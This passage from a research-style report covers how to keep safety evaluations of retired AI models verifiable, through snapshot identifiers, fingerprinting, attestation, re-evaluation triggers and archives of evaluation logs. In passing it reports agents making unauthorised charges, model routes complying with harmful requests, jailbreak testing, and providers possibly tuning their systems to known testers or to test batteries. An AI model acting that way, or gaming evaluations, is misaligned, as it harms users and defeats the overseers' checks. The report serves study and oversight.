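The last round tested whether the bias depended on the language-learning startup. Facchini added five others, including delivery software, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. Founders from elite universities received more in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and startup, and the difference was statistically significant in 33. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the effect again varied, and for each of the other five models it was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large for one startup as for another. Every model judged the startups in the same order, so some of that variation may reflect the time of the request.

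These data are a fairly weak test of the theory. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. For the last round, Facchini wrote an analysis plan before sending any requests, but kept it as a dated local file instead of registering it publicly. Facchini also amended the plan once after seeing data. The main published analysis departs from the plan in three ways, including the choice of outcome. These departures probably matter little, since the planned outcome gives a significant difference in 33 or 34 of the 36 combinations, depending on how strict the test is.

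The choice of bias is a more serious limit. The study tested a preference that every model seemed to share, so the successors were likely to have it too. Other flaws may be specific to one model, such as a jailbreak that works on only one snapshot. Facchini's theory allows for such flaws, but the study did not test any. The study also covered only investment decisions, so it offers no direct evidence about refusals of harmful requests.

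### Fifty approval decisions

A smaller experiment, which Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed in August 2026, shows what can happen to individual decisions. Siddiqui had asked four models on Groq's service to approve or decline each of 50 cases and give a reason. Each model judged every case three times at temperature zero, and its most common answer counted as its decision. All four models have open weights, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about closed ones.

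Siddiqui first compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-OSS 20B with GPT-OSS 120B, and described each pair as a predecessor and its successor. Ku found that this was wrong because OpenAI had released GPT-OSS in both sizes on the same day, and Groq recommended different replacements for the Llama models. Siddiqui published a correction, and Ku re-paired the stored responses to match Groq's recommendations, which required no new requests. By the time the reanalysis came out on 28 August, Groq had already withdrawn both Llama models from customers without an enterprise contract.

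The table includes the original pairs because DigitalOcean has recommended both of those replacements at some point.

| Old and new model | Host that recommended the change | Cases approved, old and new | Decisions reversed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-OSS 120B | Groq | 23 and 6 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 25.9% to 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 20B | Groq | 49 and 17 | 32 of 50 (64%) | 50.1% to 75.9% |
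| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B | DigitalOcean, earlier list | 49 and 23 | 26 of 50 (52%) | 38.5% to 65.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B to GPT-OSS 120B | DigitalOcean, November 2026 | 17 and 6 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 19.1% to 43.8% |

A Wilson interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count. A rate p falls inside the 95% interval if the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, where n is the number of cases. For 19 reversals in 50 cases, the 95% interval runs from about a quarter to about a half. The calculation treats the cases as independent draws from one population, so the interval does not apply to other kinds of decisions.

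The 64% figure is weak because it mostly measures how much stricter GPT-OSS 20B was than Llama 3.1 8B. Llama approved 49 of the 50 cases, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-OSS declined 33, and any model that declined 33 cases would have reversed at least 32 of Llama's decisions, whichever cases those were.

GPT-OSS 120B's greater strictness also explains much of the 38% reversal rate. It approved 6 applications, compared with 23 for Llama 3.3 70B, a drop that requires at least 17 of the 19 reversals. It declined 18 of the 23 applications that Llama had approved, so a reviewer who asked it about one of them would usually have got the opposite answer.

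The settings also differed within both of Groq's pairs. Siddiqui limited the Llama models to 120 tokens per response but gave the GPT-OSS models 900 tokens and a low level of reasoning, so some reversals may come from the settings rather than the models. The settings matched within each of the original pairs. The 30% for the two GPT-OSS models is therefore arguably the cleanest of the four figures. It also describes a replacement that a host actually recommends, since DigitalOcean withdrew the smaller model on 10 November, although DigitalOcean may run the models differently from Groq.

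Answers changed far less often when the same model was asked again. In each family, the three answers disagreed in only 2 of the 100 combinations of model and case. Three repeats can easily miss occasional variation. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that even 30 identical answers would be compatible with a model that answers differently up to 11% of the time, and that it would take 157 to bring this limit below 2.4%. But repeat variation would have to be much greater than the experiment suggests to explain reversals in 30% or 38% of cases.

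A newer model can also be better on average and still get cases wrong that the old one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one grading method, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the cases wrong that Llama 3 had judged correctly, and Llama 3 got 21.8% of the cases wrong that Llama 3.1 had judged correctly. The successor to a retired judge model can likewise make new errors when a reviewer uses it to re-score stored responses.

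### What a reviewer can conclude from a successor

Suppose a retired model answered 30 of 1,000 harmful requests, and its successor answers 25 of the same 1,000. The reviewer now knows that the problem still exists, which may be all that someone deciding whether to use the new model needs to know. The result also makes the old finding more believable, because a related model fails in the same way.

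The successor's result does not confirm the figure of 30. In Facchini's data, a reviewer who used the newer model's elite gap to estimate the old one's would have put DeepSeek's 2.4 times too high and Google's about a third too low. No single correction would have fixed both errors. If the successor answered none of the 1,000 requests, that would not show that the old model was free of the problem either, since the developer may have fixed it in between.

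A successor is even less useful for examining a single past decision. The expert witness in the earlier medical example could send the successor the patient's message without the misleading sentence. But if the answer differed from the retired model's, the witness could not tell whether the missing sentence or the change of model was the cause.

A comparison made before the shutdown is much more informative. Until 14 January 2027, an evaluator can send the same requests to GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Luna on the same day, repeat each request to measure ordinary variation, and save both sets of responses.

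## Linking a published safety evaluation to the model that was served

Saved responses are evidence about a model only if a later reviewer can tell which model produced them. Similarly, to check a published safety result, a reader has to know which snapshot the developer tested and whether customers were using that snapshot.

Courts use the term "chain of custody" for the record that connects an exhibit to the object the police originally found. Abraham and Bucknall apply the idea to AI models. In their study, a published evaluation has a chain of custody if it meets three conditions:

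- The document gives a unique identifier for the model that the developer tested.
- Customers can still reach the model under that identifier through the API.
- The document describes the method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluation.

Every model fails the second condition when its last host shuts it down. A reviewer can then link an evaluation to the model only if somebody established the link before the shutdown and kept the proof.

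### What developers publish and what outsiders can confirm

For their Silent Updates Scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall answered 29 questions about each of nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked four further questions about seven companies that host models. They used only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and backed the scores with more than 270 rows of quoted evidence. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies. Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples wherever every developer scored zero, so those zeros are probably the most reliable scores.

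OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with 8. The answers to individual questions are more useful here than the totals.

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
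| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9, partially |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 partly links its results to the model that was served. Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, but for some dangerous capabilities it gives the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. That worst-case score is useful for judging risk, but it may not describe the model that customers used.

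The zero for outside confirmation depends on a strict reading of the Scorecard's question, which is whether public information connects the API model to a published evaluation. Anthropic has a fair claim to a point on that wording, but Abraham and Bucknall withheld it because nothing public proves that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the identifier match the ones Anthropic tested. A zero is therefore not evidence that a developer swapped any of them.

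*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applied somewhat different conditions from the first audit and got the same result. It reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts for three things: a stated version for the evaluated model, a version identifier visible through the API, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour triggers a new evaluation or narrows an old claim. None of the 13 companies provided all three.

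The ICML paper also reports four small probes of running systems. They examined responses that steer users towards safer content without refusing, differences between services offering DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and changes over 30 days of repeated testing with fixed settings. Behaviour could vary in all four respects. Because no public record tied the running systems to a specific evaluated model, the researchers could not clearly attribute the differences to a cause.

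### Tracing a score for GPT-5

GPT-5 is well documented, but the link between its published safety evaluations and the model that was served is still incomplete. Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as their worked example, and the documents contain further gaps.

Suppose a reviewer wants to check one score in OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI added known jailbreaks to requests about non-violent crime and used a judge model to check the responses for content that breaks OpenAI's policies. The model it calls gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995, where 1 would mean no unsafe responses.

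The reviewer first needs a model identifier to use in API requests. OpenAI's API page, *GPT-5*, lists the alias gpt-5 and one snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but not gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI published the system card on 7 August 2025 and wrote in it that API customers get the thinking model. The snapshot is therefore very probably gpt-5-thinking, but the reviewer has to infer this from the matching date.

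It is also unclear whether every figure comes from that snapshot. In one test of deceptive behaviour, OpenAI used a "near-final version" of gpt-5-thinking. Microsoft's testers worked with several checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. OpenAI ran its tests for the most severe risks with a verbosity setting higher than any the API offered, so customers could not have repeated those tests exactly even at launch. OpenAI warns that verbosity can affect results. For the older models in the comparisons, OpenAI took scores from the latest live versions, which may differ slightly from the versions it had tested at launch.

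The rule that the judge model applied is also uncertain. The model checked responses for violations of OpenAI's policies, which apply to the whole service and not to a particular snapshot. A reviewer who re-scores the responses under a later version of those policies may therefore apply a different standard.

Safety results are even harder to link to a served model for gpt-5-main, the faster model that OpenAI does not list among the models directly available through the API. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, dated 15 August and 3 October. The August version scored slightly lower than gpt-5-main in all four jailbreak categories, for example 0.926 against 0.934 for non-violent crime. The difference could be noise, or OpenAI could have changed the model in the eight days after launch, and we cannot tell which from the labels.

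The difference between August and October was much larger. On a new test with conversations in which users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the August version scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models had handled badly, so the scores don't reflect typical error rates. But an archive labelled only "GPT-5 in ChatGPT" could contain responses from either version. OpenAI wrote the test after releasing the August version, and could run it on that version only because it had kept the model.

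In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still used this kind of label, calling the model gpt-5.4-thinking. Adding one line with the snapshot's identifier would remove the first of these gaps, but it would not show that the snapshot stayed the same afterwards.

### What a model name proves

An API response usually includes the name of the model. The provider's server writes that name, and customers have no way to check it.

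*The name is not the model* (2026), a study on the forum LessWrong, tested how much responses can differ between services offering a model under the same name. Its author sent 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other hosts. Eleven judge models graded the responses. The median judge rated 57% of the OpenRouter responses harmful, compared with 12% of Google's. The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible, so neither figure is the rate in normal use.

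The author then compared two OpenRouter routes that returned the same dated version name. One route complied with 25 requests that the other refused, and refused none that the other complied with. The study covers one model and one forwarding service, and relies on OpenRouter's own route labels. It shows that routes with the same version name can differ greatly in safety behaviour, but not how often they do.

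More detailed labels have not solved the problem. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied the system fingerprint, OpenAI's code for the configuration that produced a response. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same request, with fixed settings, 11,600 times to each of six model names. OpenAI had estimated that the code would change a few times a year, but each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes in two months. Even for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest of the six, the most common code appeared in only 18.8% of responses.

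A new code does not prove that the weights or the behaviour changed, because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers. Still, anyone who had saved the codes could work out which snapshot the alias gpt-4o pointed to, because the alias shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses API.

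Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim *bound* if its identifier leads to the same configuration for the entire period, region and group of users that the claim covers. An *unbound* claim may be true of the system that was tested, but later readers cannot tell which system that was.

Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the Scorecard, comes closest to binding claims in practice. It identifies each deployed version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents that changes if the contents change. Replicate also keeps older versions available under their hashes, so an evaluator who records the hash can return to the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies.

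A hash prevents anyone from quietly reassigning an old identifier to a new model. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they request, and the arrangement covers only models that Replicate hosts. But a developer of closed models could publish a hash of its weights without revealing them, since nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. Anyone who later gained access to the stored weights could check that they matched the published hash.

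### Signed responses and tests of identity

Ristea and Mavroudis propose two ways to establish which system answered a request. With *attestation*, the provider runs the model in a protected area of the hardware. The hardware makes a record of the weights and configuration, which would change if either did, and signs each response with a key tied to that record.

Attestation would suit retired models particularly well, because a reviewer could check the signature on a saved response without running the model. However, the provider has to take part and set the system up honestly, and the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale does not yet exist.

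The other method, *behavioural fingerprinting*, needs no help from the provider. An outsider collects a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and later checks whether new answers follow the same pattern.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, each model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The researchers wrote five prompts that ask for a choice from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. They collected 1,000 answers to each prompt as a reference, then compared these with 50 answers to each from the service under test.

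Suppose the reference model answered 7 in 600 of 1,000 trials, and the service later answers 7 in 20 of 50. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the common rate is 620 out of 1,050, or 59%, so we would expect about 29.5 sevens in the new sample. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over four counts, the sevens and the other answers in each sample. The total is 7.9, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 times (p = 0.005).

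The researchers combine the results from the five prompts by converting each p-value into tan[π(½ − p)] and averaging these numbers to get T. The combined p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π. A very small p-value becomes a very large number, while a p-value of ½ becomes zero, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. If the other four prompts in the example each gave p = 0.5, the combined p-value would be 0.025, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

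Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models. They examined how error rates varied with sample size for four models, and on those four the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. Collecting the reference answers cost between 6 and 96 cents per model, and each later check cost less than 5 cents.

The test cannot distinguish a different model from the same model with a change such as a new system prompt. This is a serious drawback for a customer who wants to accuse a reseller of fraud. It matters less to a safety reviewer, because a new system prompt can also make an evaluation result out of date.

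*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs even fewer requests. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token, so the answer varies even at temperature zero. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 hosted services for 23 days, usually with five such prompts and three samples of each per day, and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. The method works best at temperature zero, which some newer services no longer offer.

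Both methods compare new answers with old ones, so somebody has to collect the old ones before the shutdown. Somebody also has to identify the prompts that produce ties by testing the model itself while it is still running, because Chauvin and colleagues found that a tie on one model is almost no help in predicting whether a different model will have one on the same prompt.

A reviewer can use stored reference answers to check whether a model that survives on another company's cloud, or one that the developer brings back, still behaves like the original. Even if the model is gone for good, a reviewer can compare two evaluators' stored answers to judge whether they tested the same system, provided each ran the same five prompts on the day of their safety tests.

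A match does not prove that two systems are identical. Reference answers from the public service also do not link that service to the version the developer evaluated before release. The developer could provide this link by running the same prompts on the evaluated version and publishing the answers with its safety report. This would cost very little at Miao and colleagues' prices.

### Which changes should require a new evaluation

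Knowing that a system has changed still leaves the question of whether the old safety results apply. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML 2026 paper, argues from a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably establish whether it will stay safe after an update. But repeating every evaluation after every small change would be very expensive. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences:

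- A *capability trigger* applies when benchmark scores or refusals shift beyond a set limit, or a new dangerous capability appears. The developer must then repeat the full evaluation.
- A *drift trigger* applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit. The developer must then update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies when the developer changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the available tools. The developer must then log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

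The component trigger would have covered the safety filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5. It is also the easiest of the three triggers to apply, because the developer knows when it has changed a filter and nobody has to agree on a numerical limit. Abraham and Bucknall offer only illustrative limits for the other two.

Developers could optimise for the test battery, keeping scores steady on its prompts while behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this risk and suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret prompts, but concede that this would reduce the problem without eliminating it. Ristea and Mavroudis would use both public and secret prompts. If answers to the public ones stay stable while answers to the secret ones change, the developer may have adapted to the public set.

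Secret prompts make it harder for other researchers to repeat a check. But once no service offers the model, there is nothing left to optimise, so the testers can publish the prompts with the saved answers.

A fixed battery of tests can also miss a change that nobody tried to hide. The largest improvement in ChatGPT's default model between August and October 2025 was on the mental-health test, which did not exist in August. No score on the older tests of disallowed content in OpenAI's addendum changed by more than 0.125, so a battery fixed at launch would have shown only a modest change.

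### Terms of service that restrict testing

Outsiders also need permission to run these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict or could restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking directly, forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which a company could stretch to cover benchmarking.

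As an example of enforcement, Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. The uncertainty may still discourage a small research group that cannot risk a dispute or losing its account.

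Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. The ban on commercial purposes seems too strict, since it could exclude auditing firms that charge for their work. Notifying the provider after the test would be safer because, as Ristea and Mavroudis warn, a provider that recognises a tester's requests can tune its system to them. They recommend making such requests look like ordinary traffic.

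## Archiving the responses: what public evaluation logs preserve and cost

An evaluator who knows which model answered and has permission to test it still has to save the responses before the model is shut down. Saving plain text costs almost nothing. Saving records of agents costs more because screenshots and copies of the test environment take up far more space, and because someone may have to remove private or dangerous material before publication.

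### What Princeton's leaderboard records

Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. In each run, an agent attempted one task, such as changing a flight booking for a simulated customer. The runs cost about $40,000, and the logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The project's website, *HAL*, now lists 26,597 runs.

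The logging program Weave records every call to the model and its settings, every use of a tool, and the number of tokens. It labels each call with its task, so a reviewer can follow an agent from the first instruction to the final answer. HAL also copies back the files the agent produced and any error messages. To control costs, it then deletes the container or virtual machine in which the agent worked.

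A reviewer therefore can't restart a task from the middle. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this limits what they can say about causes. A log may show that an agent failed after its browser crashed, but to learn whether it would otherwise have succeeded, they would have to save the state at the crash, correct the fault and let the agent continue, which they could not afford to do. They also ran most combinations of model and benchmark only once, so the logs rarely show how much an agent's results vary.

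The archive already covers several retired models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 will soon join them.

Princeton encrypts the logs to keep the test questions and answers in them out of new models' training data. Automated scrapers that gather whatever they find can't read the encrypted files, but anyone who wants to read them can, because Princeton also publishes the decryption script.

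Agents can also look up leaked answers during a test. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer online, in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper, though in some cases the agent ignored it. An unencrypted archive of transcripts would give agents another place to find the answers.

### What the logs revealed that the scores did not

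Benchmarks for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details, so only the transcript shows which happened. In HAL's simulated airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method.

Both examples come from runs whose scores Kapoor and colleagues discarded. The agent software, taken from the benchmark's official repository, gave the model worked examples before each task, including questions from the test itself. The team had spent about $1,000 on the runs before they found the leak by analyzing the logs. A reader with only the scores could not have discovered it. The transcripts are still useful as examples of unsafe actions, even though the accuracy figures are worthless.

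Reviewers can also use logs to separate a model's mistakes from faults in the service. If an agent hits a provider's rate limit and doesn't retry, the benchmark may mark the task as a wrong answer. A reviewer who can see the error message can remove that task from the count.

### HELM and Inspect

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) maintains HELM, a group of leaderboards for language models. According to CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), every HELM leaderboard gives readers access to all requests and responses. CRFM's *Downloading Raw Results* explains how to copy the files from a public cloud folder without an account.

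Readers can also download particular versions of some projects, which matters when Stanford finds a mistake. On 3 June 2026, it added a correction to the Arabic leaderboard because a bug had affected version 1.0.0. Someone who had cited that version would need the old files to see how the bug changed the result.

Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* announced that from 1 June 2026 volunteers would keep HELM's code and leaderboards available but add no new evaluations. It warns that existing tests may break as providers change their APIs and withdraw models. Princeton has also paused adding new models to HAL's leaderboard, so someone else will have to archive the responses of closed models released this autumn.

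Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has its own log format, and whoever runs a test decides whether to publish the log. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every evaluation, including those that fail partway. The log contains the model and settings, and the input, output, correct answer and score for each item. If someone later changes the labels attached to a log, Inspect records the edit and where it came from.

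By default, Inspect saves the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. An evaluator who wants all of them, perhaps to keep identifying codes the provider returned, has to switch on full logging before the test. Inspect can also produce short summaries of each item, but these omit images and cut long text, so they can't replace the full log.

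| Record | What it contains | Who can read it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Every model call, with settings, tool use and token counts | Anyone who runs the decryption script | No saved environments, and new models paused |
| HELM | Every request and response | Anyone | No new evaluations since 1 June 2026 |
| Inspect log | Inputs, outputs, correct answers, scores, settings and images | Whoever the evaluator chooses | Most raw API calls, by default |

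Evaluators can read these files in programs other than the one that made them. Transluce, which makes the transcript analysis tool Docent, offers a converter for Inspect logs. Princeton also used Docent on its own logs.

### What ten years of storage costs

Suppose a cloud company charges 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, or $3 per gigabyte over ten years. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so HAL's 2.5 billion tokens come to about 10 gigabytes. Storing them for ten years would cost about $30, less than a thousandth of the $40,000 spent on the runs.

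Compression lowers the storage cost further. Inspect's standard files are typically an eighth the size of the same log in plain text. At that ratio, the HAL text would cost less than $4 to store for ten years, and three separate copies would cost about $11.

The 1,000-request test from the first section would be even smaller. If each request and its response totaled 1,000 tokens, the test would take up 4 megabytes and cost 1.2 cents to store for ten years.

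Storing a million tokens for ten years costs 1.2 cents. In September 2025, running a model on a million input tokens cost from 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 with Claude Opus 4.1, the two ends of the range that Kapoor and colleagues report. Storage therefore adds 12% to the input price of Gemini 2.0 Flash and less than 0.1% to that of Claude Opus 4.1. These percentages will rise if models become cheaper, even though storage won't cost more.

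These estimates are low because real files contain more than the text. Stanford gives a size of a few hundred gigabytes for most HELM projects and more than a terabyte for the largest, HELM Classic. Storing a terabyte for ten years costs $3,000 at the assumed price. The comparison with HAL's $40,000 may also slightly understate the relative cost of storage. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard for one of the nine benchmarks, notes that its costs leave out the discounts providers give for repeated input, so the real bill was probably lower.

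Popular archives also cost money to share. If the cloud company charged 10 cents for each gigabyte downloaded, every full copy of HELM Classic would cost about $100, and thirty copies would cost as much as ten years of storage.

A small safety archive avoids most of these problems. An early HAL collection on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, *agent-evals/results*, includes encrypted results from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Two of its files are 11.8 and 14.3 megabytes, and storing the larger one for ten years would cost about 4 cents.

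### Why agents cost more to archive

An agent's model usually receives the whole history of the task at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model receives 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on. After n steps, the total is 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2. For 100 steps, that is about 5 million tokens, although the full history is only 100,000 tokens long.

A log that saves every call in full is therefore about 50 times larger than necessary after 100 steps, and about 500 times larger after 1,000. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has saved repeated messages only once and compressed the files more tightly. UK AISI found that this reduced log sizes about tenfold on typical agent benchmarks, and more on longer tasks. Evaluators can also convert their old logs to the new format.

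Screenshots don't compress nearly as well as text. Suppose a web agent takes 50 screenshots of one megabyte each. By default, Inspect stores full copies as text, which takes four bytes for every three in the original, so the images take up 67 megabytes before compression. The text of an average HAL run takes up less than half a megabyte. An evaluator can leave the images out, but then a reviewer can't see what was on the page when the agent clicked "Buy".

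Complete copies of the test environment are even larger. The table uses the assumed price of $3 per gigabyte for ten years of storage. The last two rows are hypothetical because HAL did not save an environment for each run and only some of its agents work from screenshots.

| Archive | Size | Ten years of storage |
|---|---|---|
| Text of HAL's 21,730 runs | 10 GB | $30 |
| HELM Classic | More than 1 TB | More than $3,000 |
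| 50 screenshots for each HAL run | 1.4 TB | $4,300 |
| A separate 5 GB environment for each HAL run | 109 TB | $326,000 |

The last figure is eight times what it cost to generate the runs. But an evaluator rarely needs a separate copy of the environment for each run, because every agent that attempts a task starts from the same one. One 5-gigabyte copy for each of 1,000 tasks would cost $15,000.

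Tasks can also become unusable when their environment isn't archived. CORE-Bench, one of HAL's benchmarks, asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The HAL team had to remove one task because the code downloaded a dataset from a web address that had stopped working. A saved copy of the dataset would have kept the task usable.

Staff time can easily cost more than storage. If a reviewer earning $50 an hour spent ten minutes checking each of HAL's transcripts for private or dangerous content, the work would cost about $181,000. Automated filters reduce this cost, but people still have to check the filters. If access is controlled, staff also have to decide who may see the files. HAL avoids most of this expense because its tasks come from public benchmarks and involve few real people.

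### Grading old responses again

Graders make mistakes that nobody notices until someone reads the responses. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* gives a common example, a correct answer in a format that the grading program didn't recognise, which a reviewer can check for in the transcript.

The effect can be large. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that extracts a model's final answer from its response to a mathematics question. The model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its responses were the same. This was one model on one benchmark, so the size of the jump may not be typical.

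*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, scored 78% on the benchmark when Nicholas Carlini tested it with Anthropic's own agent software, compared with 42% using HAL's. Carlini also found grading errors. The benchmark's designers had run each task three times and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three results were identical, the range allowed no variation, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation.

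The HAL team read the responses to the affected tasks, marked eight as correct and removed the task with the dead link, which raised the score to 95%. The team says such errors were hard to spot when the best agents scored only about 20%. The same errors may have lowered some older agents' scores, and a reviewer can check this in HAL's logs even for models that have since been retired.

A new grading rule can also change the conclusion even when the first rule contained no error. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can track permissions that people grant and withdraw. The models wrote notes as events arrived. On tasks with expiring permissions, Google's Gemma 4 failed all 32 pairs of cases under a rule that required the notes to list exactly the permissions in force.

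The researchers also fed the saved notes to a simple program that used no language model and checked whether it made the right decision in four later situations. Gemma's notes passed this test in 30 of the 32 pairs. The notes still listed expired permissions, but with the correct end dates, so the program could ignore them. A published score of 0 out of 32 would have made the notes look useless.

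Choi and colleagues also checked that their original grading was repeatable. Without making new requests to the models, they ran the same fixed version of the grader on 1,952 archived runs and 624 supplementary records, and the results matched the archive. The match shows that the grader applies its rule consistently and that the stored files lead to the reported scores, but it can't show that the rule is a good one.

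One software fault shows a limit of re-scoring. The program that passed Gemma's tool calls to the test environment had missed three valid calls. In tests that asked for only one final response, the team could correct the stored results. But in interactive tests, the missed calls would have changed what the model saw next, so the team had to run the model again 180 times. They could do this because Gemma's weights are public. With a retired closed model, they would have had to discard the affected runs.

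Outsiders can't repeat the full check because the public package contains code and processed results but not the raw responses. They have to rely on the team's own report that all 1,952 runs matched.

### When nobody kept the responses

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, describe losing the evidence for one of their results. Their program finds security flaws in code and uses a small language model, running on the user's computer, to explain them. They had published that 57% of the explanations referred only to code the model had been shown. When they audited the figure, they found they had not kept the individual outputs. Their record of which code version produced the result was also unreliable, because the version it named did not exist when the run began.

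The researchers had kept item-level records from two other runs. In these records, every failed explanation named a function or variable that was not in the evidence. A shorter prompt seemed to raise the success rate from 56% to 72%, but the records showed that the original rule had left out the 8 of 80 cases in which the model cited no code. The rate was 65% when the researchers counted those cases as failures.

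The 57% figure cannot be corrected, but Ghifiardi and Rachman have the model on their own computer, so they plan to run a new test with better records. An evaluator who lost the responses of a retired closed model could not test the model again.

Singh audited how often published work provides item-level outputs to support claims that a compressed model, a smaller version made to run more cheaply, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible sources released outputs for the tasks on which its claim rested, though three released outputs for other tasks. The sample is small and contains no safety evaluations, so it provides little evidence about how often safety testers keep model responses. Still, it suggests that withholding or discarding outputs is normal in at least one part of the field.

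Overall scores can hide a lot of disagreement between models. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Elsewhere, two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 percentage points overall, but on 17.7% of the questions only one of them was right.

Item-level records also allow later comparisons with fewer questions. Suppose a reviewer wants to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a margin m. If exactly one model is right on a share d of the questions, the reviewer needs about 6.18 × d/m² questions. The factor 6.18 assumes a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of success when the models are equally accurate. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the typical d in Singh's data was 0.14, so a margin of 2 percentage points requires 2,164 questions. Without matched item-level scores,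 the reviewer has to replace d with 2p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and needs 7,727 questions.

A reviewer who has a retired model's score on each question can use the cheaper method to compare that model with its successor. The saving would probably be smaller than in Singh's data, because a successor tends to differ more from the old model than a compressed copy does.

### Retired judges and missing reasoning

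Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the HAL transcripts for behaviour such as breaking an instruction. After GPT-5 is shut down, reviewers will still have the transcripts and the written rules, but they will probably need a different judge.

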